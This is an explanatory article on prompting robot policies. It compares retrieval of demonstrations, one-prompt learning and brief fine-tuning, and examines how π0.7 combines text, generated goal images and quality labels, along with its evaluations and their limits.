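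Liu and colleagues conclude that an example helps if its actions suit the current goal, whichever task it comes from. When the robot had to turn on a stove, the software mostly retrieved moments from "turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it", which starts with the same movement, and the robot succeeded every time. The software also mixed up putting a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet with putting it on top of the cabinet. Those examples can help the robot pick up the bowl but could mislead it about where the bowl goes.

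The 26.0% success rate with random examples is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the policy may benefit even from unrelated demonstrations or may be able to disregard them. They didn't test it without demonstrations, so they can't tell which. RICL's original tests support the idea that the policy can disregard them, because it did as well as the original VLA on three familiar tasks when its examples were irrelevant. Random moments from 25 tasks also don't consistently point to one wrong task, unlike the complete wrong demonstrations given to StellaVLA.

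The absolute scores are probably higher than they would be on new tasks in general, because the researchers kept only tasks in which the policy had succeeded at least once in ten trial runs with image-based retrieval.

### One prompt, a small buffer or brief fine-tuning

The table compares what each method needs for a new task. The success rates come from different robots and tasks, so they can only be compared between rows for the same model.

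| Method | Recordings per new task | Training per new task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, one prompt | 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, briefest fine-tuning | 1 minute | 1 step | 66.5% (a held-out task) |
| GEN-1.5, brief fine-tuning | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 steps | 83% |
| VICTR, retrieval | 10 demonstrations, about 2 minutes | None | 23.8% |
| RICL, retrieval | 20 demonstrations | None | 31.25% |
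| π0-FAST-DROID, fine-tuned | 20 demonstrations | 1,000 steps | 31.67% |
| RICL, retrieval and fine-tuning | 20 demonstrations | 1,000 steps | 61.67% |

A single prompt takes by far the least effort, and the user can replace it at once if it doesn't work. But it gives only one example of how to do the task, and Generalist AI describes skills learned this way as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. A small buffer takes minutes to record and gives the software more situations to choose from. In VICTR's tests, the benefit of adding demonstrations levelled off at around five.

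Sridhar and colleagues treat the success rates of retrieval (31.25%) and ordinary fine-tuning (31.67%) as about equal. A rate of 31.67% matches 19 successes in 60 attempts but is impossible with 80, so the fine-tuned models were probably tested on only six of the eight tasks. The advantage of combining retrieval with fine-tuning is clearer, because the models fine-tuned with and without retrieval used the same 20 demonstrations.

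How much fine-tuning a prompt can replace depends on the model. Skild AI estimates that prompting S1 with one video worked as well as fine-tuning a comparable VLA, which takes written instructions, on about 380 demonstrations. S1 completed 66% of the steps in unseen tasks, while the VLA completed 86% after fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that it could attempt the remaining ones. GEN-1.5 needed far fewer demonstrations to benefit from fine-tuning, but its tasks were much shorter.

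Retrieval and prompting also require more computation during the task. RICL's context has four times as many tokens as the original VLA's, and the robot takes about a third longer. For StellaVLA, adding a demonstration raised the time for one prediction from 64 to 183 milliseconds. Storing and reusing the computations for the demonstration, which stays the same throughout the task, reduced this to 91. VICTR and RICL can't save as much this way because they replace their examples as the task progresses. Fine-tuning alone adds nothing to the context, but fine-tuning separately for each task produces a different set of weights for each one.

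## π0.7: instruction, goal image and quality label in one prompt

A sentence, a picture and a score usually leave different parts of a task unclear, so a prompt that contains all three can specify the task more fully than any one of them. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, announced π0.7, a robot model that takes this kind of prompt. The prompt contains the task and its current step in words, pictures of what the scene should look like next, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. VIMA, a simulated robot agent from 2022, is an early example of mixing signals in one prompt.

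### VIMA: pictures among the words

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) defined a prompt as a sequence in which each element is either text or an image. A user can write "put", insert a picture of an object, write "into" and insert a picture of a container. The user can also ask the agent to match a goal image of the finished table, or to copy a motion shown in a few video frames. A prompt can even introduce a new word, such as "dax", by showing a picture of the object it names and then using the word in an instruction.

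VIMA's benchmark has 17 kinds of simulated tabletop task. The researchers held out four kinds and used a script with access to every object's exact position to produce 50,000 recordings for each of the other 13, or 650,000 in total. VIMA learned from these recordings by behaviour cloning. An object detector finds the separate objects in each image, VIMA turns each object into tokens, and a pretrained language model processes these tokens together with the words. The actions are coarse, such as picking something up at one point and putting it down at another, so VIMA had little to learn about movement.

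Jiang and colleagues gave the same mixed prompts to several other designs, including one modelled on Gato. VIMA succeeded up to 2.9 times as often as these designs on the held-out tasks. All of them, including VIMA, did much worse on those tasks than on familiar ones, but VIMA's drop was about half as large as the others'.

In another test, they randomly swapped words in the prompt, which could change what it asked for, and the success rate fell only slightly. They credit the language model for this robustness. But a policy that relied on the words should fail when their meaning changes, so the pictures and the layout of the prompt may often have been enough to identify the task.

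### One full prompt

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, use mixed prompts on real robots. Their model is a VLA with about 5 billion weights, including an action expert of 860 million. They give this sample prompt for a robot that is about to peel vegetables:

| Part of the prompt | Value | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal images | Up to three pictures, one per camera | How the scene should look shortly |
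| Task | Peel vegetables | The whole job |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | The current step |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the episode in timesteps |
| Quality | 5 | How well to do the task, from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | False | Whether this stretch contains an error |
| Control mode | Joint | Whether actions are joint commands or hand movements |

The model also receives the robot's joint state and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames taken a second apart. It outputs the next 50 actions, which last one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again.

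The text identifies the object and the action. "Pick up the peeler" does not specify where to hold the peeler or how to angle the gripper, but a goal image from the wrist camera can show both. Goal images can also show arrangements that are hard to describe, such as a neatly folded shirt. The quality labels specify how well the robot should work, which neither the text nor the image does.

Software calculates the speed label by rounding the episode's length to the nearest 500 timesteps. A label of 8000 therefore means 7,750 to 8,250 timesteps, or 155 to 165 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 timesteps a second. People assign the quality scores and mark the stretches that contain mistakes, such as a failed grasp.

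These labels work much like the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's target return. When the robot is in use, Ai and colleagues always set quality to 5 and mistake to false. For speed, they use the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for the task, which is fast but well within the range of the recordings. A new task has no recorded lengths, and they don't explain how they chose the number for those tasks.

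A person or another model has to supply the subtasks while the robot works. The other model, called the high-level policy, has the same design as π0.7 but outputs text. The goal images come from an image generator with 14 billion weights. Ai and colleagues built it from BAGEL, an existing image generation and editing model, by further training it on robot recordings and on videos filmed from a person's viewpoint. It learned to draw the last frame of a segment from an earlier frame, the subtask and the labels. The run-time procedure has four steps:

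1. The high-level policy or a person supplies a subtask.
2. The image generator draws how the scene should look when the subtask is complete.
3. π0.7 predicts the next actions from the whole prompt and the latest camera images.
4. When the subtask changes, or after four seconds, the generator starts on new pictures. The robot keeps moving with the old ones until the new ones are ready.

Ai and colleagues give the example of putting food on a table, with subtasks that include pushing the microwave's open button, picking up the plate and moving to the dining table. For folding a shirt, they combine goal images with the three labels and leave out the subtask text.

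### Leaving parts out during training

Only 25% of the training examples contain goal images, and 30% of those omit the subtask text. All three labels are missing from 15% of examples. In the rest, each label has a separate 5% chance of being left out. Every example includes the control mode.

So 17.5% of examples have both goal images and subtask text, and 7.5% have the images without the text. All three labels appear in about 73% of examples (0.85 × 0.95³). If the software makes these choices independently, about 13% of examples have a complete prompt, and about 1% have goal images but no subtask text or labels.

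Omitting parts of the prompt during training prepares the model for incomplete prompts. A model that had always received the quality label could behave unpredictably without it. When a part is missing, the model averages over the values it could have had, as it does with any ambiguous task signal. For example, if half of the recordings of a task have a quality of 5 and half have a quality of 2, the model imitates a mixture of the two when the prompt has no quality label.

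Few training examples include a goal image, because the model learns much faster with one. Given the current scene and the scene a few seconds later, it only has to infer the movement between them. If every example had a goal image, training would presumably do little to make the model use the text.

Three quarters of the real goal images come from a random moment in the next four seconds, and the rest come from the end of the current subtask. Ai and colleagues also train π0.7 with many generated images, so that it can cope with the flaws in such images when the robot is in use.

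### Strengthening a label

Because π0.7 can predict actions both with and without the labels, it can use the same classifier-free guidance as STEVE-1. Its action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in five steps. At each step, guidance changes the actions in the direction

∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + β [ ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C₋) ]

Here C is the full prompt and C₋ is the prompt without the labels. ∇ₐ log π is the direction in which a small change to the actions would most increase their probability. The difference in brackets is the effect of the labels, and β sets its extra weight. Ai and colleagues use β values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, and apply guidance to the labels in tasks that need dexterity. The method could also strengthen any other part of the prompt that training sometimes leaves out.

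Roughly speaking, guidance makes the probability of an action proportional to

π(a | o, C) × [ π(a | o, C) / π(a | o, C₋) ]^β

Suppose a robot can grasp a shirt carefully or sloppily. Without a quality label, the model gives the careful grasp a probability of 0.4, and a label of 5 raises this to 0.6. With β at 1.7, the careful grasp gets a weight of 0.6 × (0.6/0.4)^1.7, or about 1.20, and the sloppy one gets 0.4 × (0.4/0.6)^1.7, or about 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the careful grasp a probability of about 0.86.

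### Unfamiliar rooms and reversed tasks

Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They ran 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying objects, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. The paper gives these scores, like most of its others, only in charts.

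A second test used unusual descriptions of objects. All three models did well with ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better than the others when asked for "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate. It improved further with goal images. The image generator has to identify the object described before it can draw the result, and its training on web images probably helps.

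In the most demanding tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what the recordings show. In the training data for clearing tables, the robot puts dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. Ai and colleagues told it to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin, and gave it one point for each of 12 objects that ended up in the requested bin. A robot that ignored the instruction and sorted as usual would score zero. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. *SC3-Eval* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot policies, uses the same kind of reversal with versions of π0.5, and notes that it changes only the destinations, not the workspace, the objects or the form of the sentence.

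In the other reversed task, the researchers asked the robot to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, whereas in the recordings it always moves food from the fridge to the microwave. Goal images were critical for success. The image generator could draw the plate in the fridge from the text, giving the policy a picture to match. This probably made the policy less likely to repeat the usual movement, because what it learns from a goal image applies to many tasks.

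Partial scores on the fridge task are hard to interpret because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also requires. The other two are for removing the plate from the microwave and putting it in the fridge.

The comparisons with π0.5 and π0.6 don't isolate the effect of the prompt either, because π0.7 also has different training data and a memory of recent images. Comparing π0.7 with and without goal images gives better evidence, since the policy's weights are the same in both cases.

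### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

The training data contains many recordings of laundry folding, mostly from a light two-armed robot. It contains none from the UR5e system, which has two much larger and heavier industrial arms. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 goal images and asked it to fold a T-shirt with the UR5e arms.

For comparison, they recruited ten people who steer robots for the company. These operators were in the top 2% of its workforce by experience, with an average of 375 hours. They had folded shirts with the light robot but never with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no warm-up.

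The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. On a score that also gives credit for partly finished folds, the operators averaged 90.9% and π0.7 85.6%. The 80.6% figure is slightly inconsistent with 30 attempts, but it matches 25 successes out of 31. With about 30 human attempts, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, so the true rates could differ considerably. The operators would probably also improve with practice, so the result only shows that π0.7 can match an expert's first attempts on this robot.

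The way π0.7 folded the shirt is perhaps better evidence of generalisation than the score. Operators of the light robot tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better, so it did more than replay the recorded movements. Goal images improved the folding, and Ai and colleagues suggest that the image generator predicts grasps and cloth arrangements that are reasonable for the new robot.

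### Coaching a robot through a new task

π0.7 could do some short tasks without help, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones, although the company had not deliberately collected recordings of these tasks. It did about as well with text alone as with goal images.

The variety of the training data affected performance on some of these short tasks. Performance fell substantially when Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, but much less when they removed a random fifth.

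Longer tasks were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, describes asking the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through each step with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

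Ai and colleagues also coached the robot to empty an air fryer and to toast a bagel, which involves a toaster oven, its knob and a plate from an overhead cupboard. These tasks can take up to five minutes. π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models, which could not follow the coaching well enough, and it did better still with goal images. The coach makes the tasks easier by deciding what comes next and when each step is finished.

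The researchers then recorded which instruction the coach gave in each situation and fine-tuned the high-level policy to produce the same instructions. Afterwards, the robot performed five new tasks without a coach about as well as it had with one. Five minutes of robot control at 50 timesteps a second would require 15,000 timesteps of recorded actions, whereas a coach only has to give one sentence for each step of the task. But this method teaches the order and wording of the steps, not new movements, because the policy that controls the arm stays the same.

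Success can also depend heavily on how the coach words the instructions. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, a researcher says an early air fryer experiment had a 5% success rate, which rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task. This is encouraging for users with time to experiment, but it makes coaching results hard to interpret, because a success rate measured after that much rewording reflects the best prompt the team found, and a new user's first prompt could do much worse.

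### When worse data helps

Ai and colleagues' clearest test of the labels used recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then made four training sets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with labels and one without.

Adding worse recordings could lower performance when they had no labels, but with labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the data's average quality fell. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with target returns in Atari games.

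Suppose, for example, that 90% of the best third of recordings show a careful fold, compared with 30% of the rest. Without quality labels, a model trained on only the best third folds carefully 90% of the time, while one trained on all the recordings does so only 50% of the time. If the full set is labeled by quality, the user can still ask for a careful fold.

The labels also let π0.7 learn from recordings of other policies. For espresso making, box folding and laundry, the company had used reinforcement learning to train a specialist version of an earlier model for each task. π0.7 learned partly from the specialists' recordings, much as Gato depended on recordings from expert agents. π0.7 had similar success rates to the specialists and completed more boxes and more of the varied laundry per hour. Removing either the labels or the recordings of robots working on their own made π0.7 worse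 on all these tasks, especially in speed.

### What the prompt costs

Speed labels take almost no work because software can measure the length of an episode. For the other labels, annotators have to score episodes, mark mistakes, and divide recordings into segments and write a description of each. The image generator needs especially accurate segments because its target is the last frame of each one. Ai and colleagues don't report how much time the annotation took.

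Generating the goal images takes a lot of computation at run time. π0.7 and its high-level policy run on a single Nvidia H100, a processor made for data centres, and π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds per prediction. The image generator uses four H100s and takes 1.25 seconds for each set of images. At one set every four seconds, a five-minute task needs at least 75 sets. The generator is fast enough to keep updating the goal while the robot works, which SGE-Goal was too slow to do. A user can also leave the images out, and for the short new tasks there was little reason to include them.

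A broad dataset also makes it hard to tell how new a test task is. Ai and colleagues excluded recordings of the robot's own attempts at the generalisation tests from the training data, but they acknowledge that the data may still contain similar behaviour under a different label or as part of another task. They report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

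The air fryer task illustrates the problem. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from the DROID collection. It says these are quite different from what its robot did in the experiment. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is very close to loading a sweet potato, although a different robot does it.

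Ai and colleagues respond that recombining familiar parts is the core of the generalisation they want, and that it is equally useful whether or not the parts are new. This is reasonable for a user who wants a sweet potato cooked. But the air fryer test then supports only a claim about new combinations, and provides little evidence that π0.7 can perform a movement that no recording contains.

### Outside tests and later models

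Nearly all the evidence about π0.7 comes from its developer. Outside researchers still mostly test π0.5, whose weights are public. In November 2026, *ScaleEvals* (2026) compared five general-purpose policies, including π0.5 but not π0.7, on real robots. In the same month, *MESA* (2026) tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, without fine-tuning, in a new simulator. The best, π0.5, completed only 1.77% of intermediate subtasks, which is too low for a reliable ranking, according to the paper. These results show how badly a related model can do in an unfamiliar setting that its developer did not choose, but they can't be applied to π0.7.

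Outside access has improved since October, when Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service for the company's latest models. Customers upload their own data, fine-tune a model and run it on the company's computers. The main claims about π0.7 concern what it can do without fine-tuning, so the most useful outside test would be to give it new tasks and prompts that the tester chooses.

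Other researchers have since combined text with different visual signals. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) starts from π0.5, adds outlines of the relevant objects to the camera image, and gives their positions as text. An outline shows which object a subtask refers to, but not how the finished scene should look. The researchers leave out these cues 20% of the time during training so that the policy can cope when they are missing or wrong. They also sometimes leave out camera images to make the policy rely more on the cues.

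*PDRVLA* (2026) has the policy's own vision-language model write the current subtask, so it needs no separate high-level policy. When the model wrote a new description for every chunk of actions, most descriptions repeated the previous one. The researchers also trained a version to write out its reasoning before acting. Skipping the written reasoning at run time changed its four test scores by at most 1.2 percentage points, so such text can add delay with little benefit.

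*CoachSI* (2026) develops the idea of learning from a language coach. Its policy has one part that predicts future video and another that predicts actions. The researchers fine-tune only the video part, and the pretrained weights still produce every action. As with π0.7, the robot learns from coaching which step should come next and keeps the movements it already has.
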